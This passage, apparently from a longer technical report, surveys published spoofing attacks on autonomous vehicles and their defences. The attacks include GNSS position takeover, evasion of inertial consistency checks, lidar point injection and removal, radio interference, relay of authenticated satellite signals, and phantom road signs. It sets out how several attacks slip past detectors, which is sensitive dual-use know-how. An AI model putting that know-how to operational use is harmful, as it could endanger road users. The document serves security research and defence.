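An attacker outside the car can't read those uncertainties. In FusionRipper, the attack Shen and colleagues designed, the attacker therefore follows the car, applies a small false offset, and measures the car's position in the lane until it begins to drift. The drift probably means that the filter is in an uncertain period, so the attacker quickly enlarges the offset. As with the drone, the car steers to correct an error that exists only in its estimate, so a false deviation to the right sends it to the left.

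On six recorded drives, four on local roads and two on highways, an attack lasting up to two minutes shifted the car's position estimate far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. On the Apollo recording, using only one of the attack's two phases succeeded in no more than about 14% of attempts, and sending random false positions succeeded in under 4%.

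These rates use the settings that turned out best for each recording, which an attacker wouldn't know beforehand. With settings chosen from other drives, the averages were 84% and 81%, which are probably a better guide to the danger. Five of the recordings lacked the map that Apollo's lidar software needs, so Shen and colleagues supplied the software with true positions, which if anything made the attack harder. They also ran the full driving software in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other.

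They did not attack a real car, because of the cost and the laws against transmitting false GPS signals. They assumed that the attacker can place false positions to within a few centimetres while following a moving vehicle. When the errors were three times as large as expected, success on the Apollo recording fell to 84% and 74%. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to companies whose software is secret. According to Synced (2021), the team notified 29 companies before publication, and 17 of them had begun investigating and one was working on a fix. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) examines how the effect of GPS spoofing on fused positions changes with the car's motion, such as cruising, pulling away or turning.

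FusionRipper causes sideways deviations of metres, whereas the shuttle's 10 km limit concerns distance along the road. The attack would therefore matter most to the condition "road = mapped road". A service road may run 10 m from the approved one, and two-minute attacks still succeeded in over 91% of attempts on average when the required deviation was 10 m. Defeating the 10 km limit would take an error in the direction of travel, which the experiments did not measure. The Kalman filter uses the same arithmetic in that direction, so the take-over effect could in principle occur there too, but lidar and wheel sensors may constrain the error differently.

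### A camera that watches the lane

Apollo's fused position had sole charge of keeping the car in its lane, although the car also had cameras that could see the lane lines. Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used them for a defence called LD3. It calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position and the map and once from the lane lines in the camera image. The difference at step i is rᵢ, and LD3 keeps a running total:

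Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b)

The allowance *b* keeps ordinary differences between the two distances from setting off the alarm. If *b* were 0.6 m, a steady difference of 0.5 m would never raise the total, but a difference of 1 m would add 0.4 m at each step until the total crossed the alarm threshold. In normal driving, the two distances always agreed to within 0.6 m.

In a test on two local roads and two highways, LD3 detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks without a false alarm. On average, the car had strayed less than half a metre when LD3 detected the attack. An older detector, which predicts the vehicle's motion from a physical model and compares the prediction with the sensor readings, did little better than guessing.

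Detection alone would not have been enough. When the car braked hard but kept steering by its false position, more than three quarters of the attacks on one of the highways still reached their goal. LD3 instead combines the two estimates, giving less weight to the one with the larger recent deviation, and brakes the car at 4 m/s² to a stop in its lane. With this response, no attack reached its goal, and only four of the 562 pushed the car over a lane line. Every car came to rest inside its lane, which counts as a minimal risk condition, although a highway lane is not an ideal place to stop.

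The team calculated what the camera would have measured during each attack by adding the deviation to the camera's readings from normal driving. They also tested LD3 on a small research vehicle in a car park, at 2 and 4 m/s, feeding the errors directly into its positioning software. With LD3 the vehicle stopped within 10 cm of the lane centre, while without it the vehicle kept drifting until someone pressed the emergency button. These tests support the method, but they don't cover real radio spoofing or real driving at highway speeds.

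LD3 needs lane lines, though fewer than 1% of the successful attacks in the original FusionRipper data happened where there were none. Its designers acknowledge that an attacker could in theory bypass it by deceiving the camera and the fused position together, but they think the coordination would be very hard. A simpler problem for a domain check is that LD3 can miss a false position along the road. If a shuttle is 12 km along the road but its readings put it at 8 km, it can still be exactly in the middle of its lane. Both of LD3's distances are then zero, and it raises no alarm.

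### Comparing GNSS with inertial sensors

Inertial sensors do register motion along the road, and many autopilots use them to test each GNSS reading. The filter predicts the next position from the measured acceleration and compares the new reading with it:

T = (reading − prediction)² / (G² × S)

*S* is the expected variance of the difference, and *G* sets the tolerance. A ratio above 1 marks the reading as anomalous.

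Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, tried to defeat this test in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. Their attacker attaches a device with its own inertial sensor to the vehicle. The device moves with the vehicle, so it can predict roughly what the autopilot expects and keep the false readings close to that. An attack based on the device's inertial sensor alone eventually failed because the device's estimate drifted away from the autopilot's, and the ratio rose well above 1. When the device also accounted for how its earlier false readings had shifted the autopilot's estimate, the ratio stayed at or below 0.014. Since T is a square, the difference between the false readings and what the autopilot expected was less than 12% of what it tolerates. With a large false displacement added, the ratio still stayed below 0.5.

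This was a bench experiment. The two controllers moved together, and a telemetry radio link sent the false positions to an autopilot modified to accept them as GPS data. The experiment therefore tested the consistency check, but not how precisely an attacker could carry out the same plan with real satellite signals. The attack also requires physical access, which is hard to get, though perhaps less so for a delivery drone or a bus left unattended overnight.

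The inertial test checks only whether each new position is plausible given the last estimate, so it cannot establish where the vehicle is. Once the autopilot accepts a false reading, that reading changes the estimate used to judge the next one. A long series of small errors can therefore pass when a single large error would be rejected.

### Misleading the lidar's map matching

A vehicle can find its absolute position without satellites by matching a lidar point cloud to a stored map. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) showed in *SLAMSpoof* that an attacker can falsify this position too. They aimed laser light from the roadside at a moving ground vehicle's lidar, either to add false points, such as a wall that wasn't there, or to remove real ones. The positioning software then matched the altered cloud to the wrong place on the map.

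| Positioning software | Error when real points disappeared | Error when false points appeared |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

An error of 0.29 m is enough to put a car on the lane line of a local road. The attack's success depends heavily on the surroundings. Between buildings, the lidar can detect useful shapes on all sides, so the part of the view that the attacker can't reach is enough for a correct match. In open country, the few useful features may all lie in one direction. In simulations of KISS-ICP with false points, the average error ranged from 0.6 m at the most robust places to 16.7 m at the most vulnerable.

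The vehicle used lidar alone for its position, and Nagata and colleagues limited the sensor's range to 50 m so that the course would contain both easy and hard places. They recommend adding inertial sensors or GNSS where the surroundings have little for lidar to match. Their experiment provides little evidence about such a combined system. It also provides little about errors in distance along the route, because they measured error from the false path to the nearest point of the true one, so a position 50 m too far back on the same straight road would have counted as almost no error.

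If the shuttle's stored map ends at 10 km, as its domain does, the point cloud should no longer fit the map beyond that point, so map matching could detect that the shuttle has left its domain. But a fusion filter like Apollo's treats a poor match as an uncertain lidar reading and shifts weight to GNSS. If an attacker controls the GNSS position, the filter then relies more on the false source just as the shuttle leaves its domain. A domain check would work better if it treated a persistent failure to match the map as a reason to return "outside", although this would cause some false rejections after roadworks or heavy snow.

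### Detecting false positions

Several recent detectors address the slow drift that makes a gradual takeover hard to notice. If a test judges each reading separately, an attacker can keep every shift below its threshold. Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, found a suitable threshold of 1.79 m for their driving data. They then simulated 101 successive shifts of 1.41 m, each below the threshold, which together moved the false position about 142 m. Their detector tracks the mean and spread of the differences between GPS and the vehicle's own sensors, and flags a reading more than five standard deviations from the mean. It reached 98.4% accuracy on these attacks, and between 98.6% and nearly 100% on larger ones. All the small-step attacks used the same step size, so the results don't show how much smaller a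 step would have to be to escape detection.

Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, detect spoofing by comparing GNSS positions with those from Wi-Fi and mobile phone networks, using inertial data to smooth the result. They tested the method on a simulated self-driving platform and on Android phones under real attacks at a test event in 2024. At a low false alarm rate, it detected up to three times as many attacks as the methods they compared it with. They assume that the network positions are genuine, but allow for an attacker who blocks them.

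Network positions are too coarse to keep a car in its lane, but a domain check often needs much less precision. An independent source with an error of 100 m can easily distinguish 8 km from 12 km along a road, provided that the attacker hasn't falsified it too. The same source can't reliably tell the approved road from a service road beside it.

In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) detect spoofing by comparing a vehicle's movements with its satellite positions. A vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text together, receives four seconds of video and a written summary of changes in speed, acceleration and rate of turn. It classifies the vehicle as going straight, turning left, turning right or standing still. If the GNSS track doesn't match, the system reports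 spoofing. Two such models classified at most 32% of manoeuvres correctly on roads in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, before fine-tuning, and both reached 95% afterwards.

The fine-tuned models caught all ten false turns and all 20 cases in which the position moved while the vehicle stood still. These samples are small, and ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as about 74%. When the position froze while the vehicle kept moving, the models caught 53 and 56 of 60 four-second windows, or 88% and 93%. This last attack matters most for the shuttle, because a position frozen at 9 km would let it drive past its limit indefinitely. A detector gets a new chance every few seconds, so if its misses were independent, one with a rate of 88% would miss three windows in a row only about once in 600 times. The misses may well not be independent, because the cause of one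 miss, such as an empty road at night, is often still present in the next window.

Aldeen and colleagues altered recorded coordinates instead of transmitting false signals, and they did not focus the detector on slow drift. The 1 m/s lag in the shuttle example would be hard to detect because the vehicle and its false track both go straight ahead. The models needed 14 to 16 GB of graphics memory on a server and took about half a second per call. But with a simple rule based on speed and turning, calls were needed in only 14% of windows.

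### Authenticated signals and the problem of replay

Cryptography lets a receiver check that a navigation message is authentic. Galileo, the European satellite system, does this with a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Alongside the navigation message, which includes the satellite's orbit and time, the satellite sends a short code calculated from the message with a secret key, and it discloses the key later. The receiver stores the message and the code, waits for the key, confirms that the key comes from Galileo, and recalculates the code to check that it matches. A forger doesn't have the key until it is released, and after that receivers reject new codes made with it.

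OSNMA authenticates the content of the message but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. Chimera, a scheme proposed for GPS, also adds secret marks to the ranging code, the rapid pattern that receivers use to measure arrival times. A receiver can check the marks once it has the key. As Aldeen and colleagues point out, most self-driving vehicles now in use have older receivers that can't process either scheme, so OSNMA doesn't protect them even though it is operational.

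New receivers would make outright forgery much harder, but neither scheme reliably excludes genuine signals that arrive by the wrong route. Imagine an antenna at the 8 km mark that picks up authentic signals and relays them to the shuttle at 12 km. For satellite *i* at position qᵢ, the shuttle's receiver measures

ρᵢ = |qᵢ − r₈| + c(b + τ)

Here r₈ is the position of the relaying antenna, *c* the speed of light, *b* the error of the shuttle's clock and τ the extra delay on the way. The delay is the same for every satellite, so the receiver includes τ in its estimate of its clock error and calculates its position as r₈. The signal has valid codes and real messages, and the domain check returns "inside".

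Liu and Papadimitratos describe more flexible variants, in which the attacker delays the signals from different satellites by different amounts to produce other positions, or starts relaying a signal before fully receiving it, so that it seems to arrive earlier than it should. Unpredictable marks in the signal make this early relaying harder, but a plain relay passes them on with the rest of the signal.

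Relaying the signals over 4 km delays them by at least 13 microseconds, which a receiver with a sufficiently good clock would detect as a sudden shift in its time. A cheap quartz clock that runs fast or slow by one part in a million accumulates the same error in 13 seconds if nothing corrects it. After a long tunnel or a few minutes of jamming, a receiver with such a clock could not distinguish the relay's delay from clock drift.

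## False and missing objects: attacks on lidar

Lidar also depends on timing, so a mistimed light pulse falsifies a distance much as a relayed satellite signal falsifies a position. The sensor multiplies the echo's delay by the speed of light and halves the result, so an echo that returns from a parked car after 267 billionths of a second puts the car 40 m away. If a pulse from another laser reaches the receiver after 100 billionths of a second, the lidar may record an object at 15 m instead. The sensor assigns each point the direction it was aiming when it fired, so a false pulse can move a point nearer or farther along that line but not sideways.

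A simple lidar's pulses carry nothing that identifies their sender. The receiver registers light of the right wavelength that arrives when an echo is expected, so an attacker can replace the true echo with a stronger pulse.

### Adding and removing objects

*Injection* adds false objects to the point cloud, and *removal* hides real ones. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates attacks on lidar software, treats injection and removal as the two main forms of attack. In an injection attack, false pulses make a group of beams register the distances that a car's surface would produce. In a removal attack, false pulses move a real object's points elsewhere, either to random distances or so close that the sensor discards them as below its minimum range. The object detector, the software that finds cars and people in the point cloud, then has no group of points in the object's shape to report.

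The shuttle's formula contains no condition about objects, so hiding a pedestrian from the shuttle makes it unsafe inside its domain. Other domains include conditions on traffic. If the shuttle's makers also required a clear lane and no more than ten vehicles within 50 m, removing objects from the lidar data could make a blocked lane look clear or a crowded road look quiet, and the check would falsely accept. Injecting objects would cause a false rejection. The effects are reversed for a motorway system that may drive itself only in a traffic jam, because injected cars could make an open road look like a jam.

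These consequences for the domain check are inferences, because none of the experiments included such a check. They measured whether software detected a car or a person, and sometimes what the vehicle did next. Nagata, Koide and colleagues found in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) that lidar spoofing can also mislead map matching, even in city streets with many features.

### From ten false points to a whole car

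The first lidar spoofing attack, in 2015, relayed the sensor's own pulses back to it. A relay can only add delay, so the false object always appeared in the same direction as the attacker's device but farther away. According to *Shadow-Catcher* (2020), it could not appear closer than 20 m.

Later attackers learned the timing of the lidar's scan and matched their pulses to it, which let them place points closer to the lidar than their own device. They managed about 10 points in 2017 and 200 by 2020. A realistic car close in front of the sensor needs about 2,000, but the early attacks still worked because some object detectors report a car from very few points. This sensitivity is useful because a real car half hidden behind another also returns few points.

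*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes an improved attack that could inject more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees of the sensor's view. Each point was typically within about 10 cm of its intended distance, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 cm from one scan to the next. This is precise enough to draw a complete car or person, so the attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector.

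Sato and colleagues achieved this control only on the VLP-16, an older rotating lidar that nearly all earlier studies had also used. They measured injection on six other lidars but could not produce a shape of their choice on any of them. One of the six, also an older model, fires two lasers at once, so false points always came in pairs at the same distance. The five newer ones had either timing randomization or pulse fingerprinting, which manufacturers introduced to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other.

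### What randomization and fingerprinting stop

A lidar with *timing randomization* varies the interval between its pulses. An attacker can't predict when the next pulse will leave, so they can't choose the delay the lidar will measure. A timing error of 100 billionths of a second moves a false point by 15 m. Sato and colleagues measured the intervals of five such lidars and calculated that the randomness would scatter false points with a standard deviation of 1.5 m to 110 m, depending on the model.

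A further simulation placed an injected car up to 14 m ahead. Without randomization, five detectors trained on KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, reported the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomization, their average rates fell to between 16% and 34%. A test of one detector design, PointPillars, with five sets of training data showed that the training data mattered even more than the design.

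| Training data | False car reported, no randomization | Average with randomization |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Baidu Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data reported a car even when only 10 of its lidar points were left. They were also the hardest to fool with a removal attack, while the Waymo and Apollo versions were much easier. Adjusting a detector to resist one kind of attack may therefore weaken it against the other, just as moving the threshold of a domain check trades false acceptances for false rejections.

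*Pulse fingerprinting* lets a lidar recognise its own light. The fingerprinting lidar in the study apparently sends two pulses for each measurement and ignores returning pulses that don't have the right gap between them. Some false pulses match the gap by chance, and about 100 false points still got through. That was enough for many detectors to report a car, so fingerprinting reduced the success of injection attacks by only 3% on average. It reduced the success of removal attacks by 63%, because most of the real object's points remained.

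Timing randomization helps less against removal, because an attacker who only wants to destroy an object's shape doesn't need to know when the lidar fires. Sato and colleagues introduced the *high-frequency removal* attack, which sends pulses so rapidly that false light interferes with nearly every measurement in part of the view. Outdoors, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds, in all 100 scans.

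They also simulated the attack's effect on a car running Apollo's software and driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. With three of the lidars, including one with timing randomization, the moving car crashed in all ten trials whenever the removal began 18 m or more before the obstacle. With the fingerprinting lidar, it never crashed in 70 trials. The attack sometimes hid the obstacle from the detector, but probably not often enough to defeat the tracking software, which retains objects between scans.

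A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it would use more pulses, and eye safety limits their total power. Sato and colleagues estimate that dividing a lidar's power among N pulses per measurement reduces its range by a factor of roughly √N. A sensor with a range of 200 m would reach about 140 m with two pulses and 100 m with four. The shorter range might force the manufacturer to narrow the operating domain, for example by lowering the maximum speed.

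### Attacking a moving vehicle

Most of these experiments used a stationary lidar a few metres away. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) lists precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor among the requirements that make spoofing hard to sustain against a moving target. At 100 m, an aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 m off target.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside system that finds a lidar by its infrared light and automatically keeps the attacking laser on it as it moves. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The system aimed at the car from up to 110 m away. The researchers did four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h.

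They used high-frequency removal against a lidar with timing randomization. They used a new version of it against a lidar with fingerprinting, concentrating the pulses when the lidar is scanning the target. The table gives the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Randomized lidar, attack | Randomized lidar, no attack | Fingerprinting lidar, attack | Fingerprinting lidar, no attack |
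|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

The attack on the randomized lidar kept the pedestrian almost completely hidden until the car was 20 m away, which is about the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Higher speed did not make the attack less effective.

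The results for the fingerprinting lidar are harder to interpret at short range. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to 50% to scans in which their equipment failed to pick up the lidar's light. But at 20 to 30 m the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack, so the figure shows no effect at that distance. At 50 to 70 m, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never did during it. The samples are also small. If the lidar scans ten times a second, four runs at 60 km/h provide only about 24 scans for each ten metres of road.

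Injection also worked at 60 km/h, but only against an older lidar with a predictable scan. In that case, a false wall 20 to 30 m ahead of the car contained about 1,000 points on average.

The team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car. With the removal attack, it drove into the car at about 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted.

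The experiments did not test automated driving at high speed, because the high-speed runs used a human driver and the automated runs were slow. The self-driving vehicle also used an older lidar, without randomization or fingerprinting. The aiming system assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. According to Sato and colleagues, it cost roughly $12,000 and took a lot of engineering work. They informed five lidar suppliers and eight driving companies before publication. A company such as Waymo may have defences that nobody outside it has tested.

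### Attacks without a laser

Fingerprinting checks the light that enters a lidar, but an attacker can also interfere with the electronics behind the receiver. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with radio waves. The wires and circuits inside a lidar act as unintended antennas, so a strong radio signal can create false voltages in them. Tests on five commercial lidars produced distance errors of up to 10 cm, missing points, false points and complete shutdown, though not every model showed every effect. One model recorded more than 16,000 false points, which formed a wall all around the sensor.

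The shutdown attack exploits the lidar's own safety mechanism. A lidar monitors conditions such as its temperature, supply voltage and motor, and may turn itself off if one of them seems dangerous. Interference with the circuit that monitors the motor made a healthy lidar shut down and stay off until someone restarted it. In effect, a false reading caused a false rejection by a small domain check inside the sensor. This is closer to an attack on a vehicle's domain check than hiding a car is, although the sensor's check concerned the health of one component rather than road conditions.

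PhantomLiDAR needs less precise aiming than a laser attack but has a much shorter range. In tests on vehicles moving at less than 10 km/h, it hid the attacker's car in 436 of 500 scans (87.2%) when that car followed closely, and in 167 of 200 (83.5%) when it stood beside a bend. The roadside test worked within about 4 m. Shutting down the lidar required the antenna to be within half a metre. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial automated vehicle. They found that combining lidar with a camera showed promise as a defence.

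*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examined mirrors as a passive alternative. A mirror on the road sends the lidar's pulse sideways to another object, and the echo returns by the same route. The lidar calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line, so it places that object behind the mirror. Neither randomization nor fingerprinting should prevent this, because the pulse is the lidar's own and, as with relayed satellite signals, confirming a signal's source does not confirm its path.

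In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a *perspective-shift attack*, in which the attacker sticks a special tape over the lidar or camera. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that both sensors are accessible from outside the car and that owners rarely inspect them. Laskov's summary gives no success rates. Like Jung and Yoon's attack on the autopilot, this one requires physical access to the vehicle. If the tape shifted the whole view by the same angle, the objects would remain consistent with one another, so a check limited to that view would find no contradictions. Comparing the view with a second sensor or a stored map could still reveal the shift, as could a simple inspection before each trip.

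### Testing objects against physics

Some defences leave the sensor unchanged and look for impossible scenes in the point cloud. A real car blocks the laser, so few points should appear behind it on the same line of sight. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) used this principle, called *occlusion*, in a detector named CARLO. If many beams seem to pass through a reported car and hit something beyond it, the car is probably false.

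Shadow-Catcher applies the same idea to the ground. A lidar at height H receives no ground points behind an object of height h at distance d until the distance

D = dH / (H − h)

If a lidar is 2 m above the road and a car 1.5 m high is 10 m away, the car should cast a shadow that ends 40 m from the lidar, leaving 30 m of road behind the car with no lidar returns. A false car made of 200 scattered points leaves most of the beams unaffected, so they still reach the road where the shadow should be. On the KITTI recordings, *Shadow-Catcher* identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy and took between 3 and 21 milliseconds per object.

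That accuracy may not be enough for a domain check, which needs a low rate of false alarms. If the check wrongly rejected 5% of genuine objects, a street with 20 of them would average one false alarm per scan. Shadows also overlap in dense traffic, which makes them hard to assign to individual objects, as *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) points out.

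An attacker can also evade geometric checks. The *frustum attack* places false points on the line of sight to a real car but at a different distance, so the camera also shows a car in that direction. According to *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack evaded both CARLO and Shadow-Catcher. A domain check might then use the right number of cars but the wrong distance to one of them.

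The improved laser attack on the VLP-16 is a problem for the same defences. It can inject thousands of points, enough to overwrite every beam that would have passed through the false car, so the occlusion and the shadow both look right. Timing randomization prevents the attacker from controlling the points precisely enough to produce a solid, well-placed object that would pass the geometric tests, so hardware and software defences support each other.

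Attackers can also fake an object's shadow. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) made detectors report absent objects by creating only the shadows those objects would leave. A validation step they designed stopped all of these attacks.

Other checks follow objects over time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts how each object should move and compares the prediction with the next scans, while *ADoPT* (2023) looks for consistency in the raw points, whatever type of object the detector reports. The best injected shapes shifted by about 35 cm between scans. At ten scans a second, they would appear to move back and forth at over 12 km/h, which would be abnormal for a parked car.

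A check that validates reported objects can't detect removal, because a removed object isn't reported. Tracking objects over time helps if a car disappears after the software has begun to track it, but not if the attack hides it from the start. High-frequency removal does leave a trace, because it fills part of the view with random points. Sato and colleagues expect that a measure of disorder could detect this pattern fairly easily. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up in IEEE Sensors Journal, examines the detection of attacks at high speed and long distance.

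Recovering the hidden object is much harder than noticing the disturbance. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the altered points contain almost no information about the original scene. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full record of returning light, which ordinary lidars discard after extracting the distances. A domain check doesn't need the reconstruction. It could treat a large patch of random points as a missing reading and return "outside", but this would let an attacker stop the vehicle.

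Bad weather weakens several of these defences at once. In simulations reported in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* (Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, 2026), rain thinned out the genuine points, so a false object needed fewer points to be convincing, and tests based on occlusion, shadows or motion had less data to use. The shuttle's domain excludes rain, which would keep it out of these conditions as long as its rain reading is correct.

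## False images: projected objects, road markings and signs

The shuttle may well use a camera to detect rain, lane markings, road signs and objects. An attacker can falsify a camera's readings by putting a picture, a sticker or a written sign in its view, without a laser or a radio transmitter. Like the lidar experiments, the camera experiments measured what the software detected and how the vehicle responded. They did not measure whether a domain check failed, although one of them falsified the weather reading of a real car.

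### Why a flat picture can pass for a person

A camera with focal length f records an object of height H at distance Z as an image of height

h = fH / Z

In a single image, a 1.8 m tall person 20 m away looks as tall as a 0.9 m picture of that person 10 m away. Software has to use other clues to tell them apart, such as the texture of the surface, the lighting and whether a person would plausibly be standing there.

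Object detectors often don't learn those clues. Engineers train them on road images in which people have marked the real pedestrians, cars and signs. Almost anything in these images with a pedestrian's outline and colours is a pedestrian, so a neural network can score well by matching those features alone. Unless the images include projections labelled as false, training never penalises the network for classifying one as real.

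Software can use a camera's motion to recognise a flat picture of a solid object, but only after the car has moved a few metres. When the car drives forward by a distance *a*, the image of an object at distance Z grows by a factor of Z / (Z − a). After 5 m, a person who was 20 m away looks 33% larger, while a wall that was 40 m away looks only 14% larger. A picture of a person on that wall would also grow by only 14%. The method helps less with false road signs, because real ones are flat too.

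### Phantoms on roads and billboards

Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019), in *MobilBye*, used a drone with a projector to show false traffic signs to a Mobileye device, an add-on that warns drivers of hazards. The device read the signs as real. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, then tried projected and displayed images, which they called phantoms, on a Mobileye 630 and on two hardware generations of the Tesla Model X. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.)

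*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) describes a test on a closed road in which researchers projected an image of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla with its cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car braked to 14 mph (23 km/h), although its radar and ultrasonic sensors had no solid object to detect. An earlier preprint of the paper also reported phantom images that made a car steer into the lane of oncoming traffic.

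In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues also hid a stop sign in half a second of a fast-food video advertisement, which they played on a television that stood in for a digital billboard. A Tesla driving on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, stopped in the middle of the road.

A phantom has to appear only briefly to be detected. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, which covers a 2021 conference talk on this research, gives about 125 milliseconds for Mobileye and 400 for Tesla. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 2 m in 125 milliseconds and almost 7 m in 400. When the researchers placed a screen directly in front of the Tesla, it detected every stop sign shown for more than 416 milliseconds. Engineers could filter out more phantoms, and more dirt on the lens, by requiring objects to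 stay in view for longer. But for every half second added, a car at 60 km/h would travel more than 8 m further before responding to a real hazard.

Projections also fade in daylight. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists dependence on night-time or the sun's position as one practical weakness of phantom attacks. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a variant that needs no projector, because the attacker hides an image of a road sign in a printed advertisement.

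A phantom pedestrian changes none of the attributes in the shuttle's formula, but a phantom sign could change an attribute in other operating domains. If a vehicle may drive itself only on roads with a limit of 50 km/h or less, a phantom 50 km/h sign on a road with a higher limit could cause a false acceptance. A stored map with the correct limit would contradict the sign, as long as the vehicle's position reading is right.

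### GhostBusters

As a defence, Nassi and colleagues designed GhostBusters, which examines each reported road sign using only the camera's images. Four small neural networks check one feature each: whether the sign belongs in that place, whether its surface looks realistic, whether its brightness is normal, and whether it appears to move between images as a real object would. Another network combines their results.

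GhostBusters, which combines several networks, detected 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real sign, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. The researchers also attacked the defence with eight methods for crafting deceptive inputs. The combined system outperformed its individual networks by more than 50% in accuracy on average, because an input that fooled one network often failed against the others.

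The false alarm rate of zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers tuned the threshold to achieve it. The test set had 5,108 images of real signs and phantoms. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, zero errors on 2,500 real signs would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 0.12%. At that upper limit, a vehicle that passes a thousand signs a day would reject about one real sign daily. The real signs also came from night-time city drives and the phantoms from projections onto nine surfaces, so the results may not hold in daylight or for digital billboards.

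### A picture that turned on the wipers

The closest analogue of an attack on a domain check is in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The team tested a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. A conventional rain sensor shines light at the windscreen and measures how much comes back, which is less when there are drops on the glass. The Tesla instead used a neural network that estimated the probability that the windscreen was wet from wide-angle camera images.

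The researchers first altered images inside the car's computer. Changes that a person would hardly notice raised the network's output for one dry image from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started at high speed. They then displayed a generated pattern on a television outside the car, and the wipers switched on again although the windscreen was dry.

If the shuttle relied on this network, the pattern would make its check return "outside" in dry weather, a false rejection. Mistaking rain for dry weather would be more dangerous. Keen Lab did not attempt this, and it would probably be harder with a screen, which can add patterns to the view but can't remove the drops on the glass. The digital test does show that a very small change to an image can flip the weather reading.

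In a reply published by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla objected that a television directly in front of the windscreen is "not a real-world situation that drivers would face". It added that the result was not a safety or security issue, that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and that drivers could set the wipers by hand.

Tesla's reply is fair for windscreen wipers, because needless wiping is harmless and the screen filled much more of the view than one at the roadside would. Keen Lab suggested that advertising screens on other vehicles might have the same effect, but did not report testing this. The reply would be much weaker if the same reading decided whether a driverless vehicle may operate, because an error would strand passengers or let the vehicle drive in rain. A domain check could reduce the risk by adding a conventional rain sensor, which a picture on a screen would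 not affect.

### Lanes made of stickers

Keen Lab tested lane recognition in the same car. The researchers could hide a real lane line only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and they concluded that the function was robust against this attack. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines. But a network that can recognise a lane from fragments may also detect one where only fragments exist. When the researchers placed small stickers at an intersection, where the painted lines stop, the car detected a lane and followed it to the wrong side of the road.

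Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, used a program to search systematically for markings that people would hardly notice but that produced a clear lane in the car's output. They found some for all five scenes they tried, including a dim garage and a dirty street corner, though clean ground gave better results. In a road test at about 40 km/h, the stickers led a Model S 5.1 m off course and into the oncoming lane.

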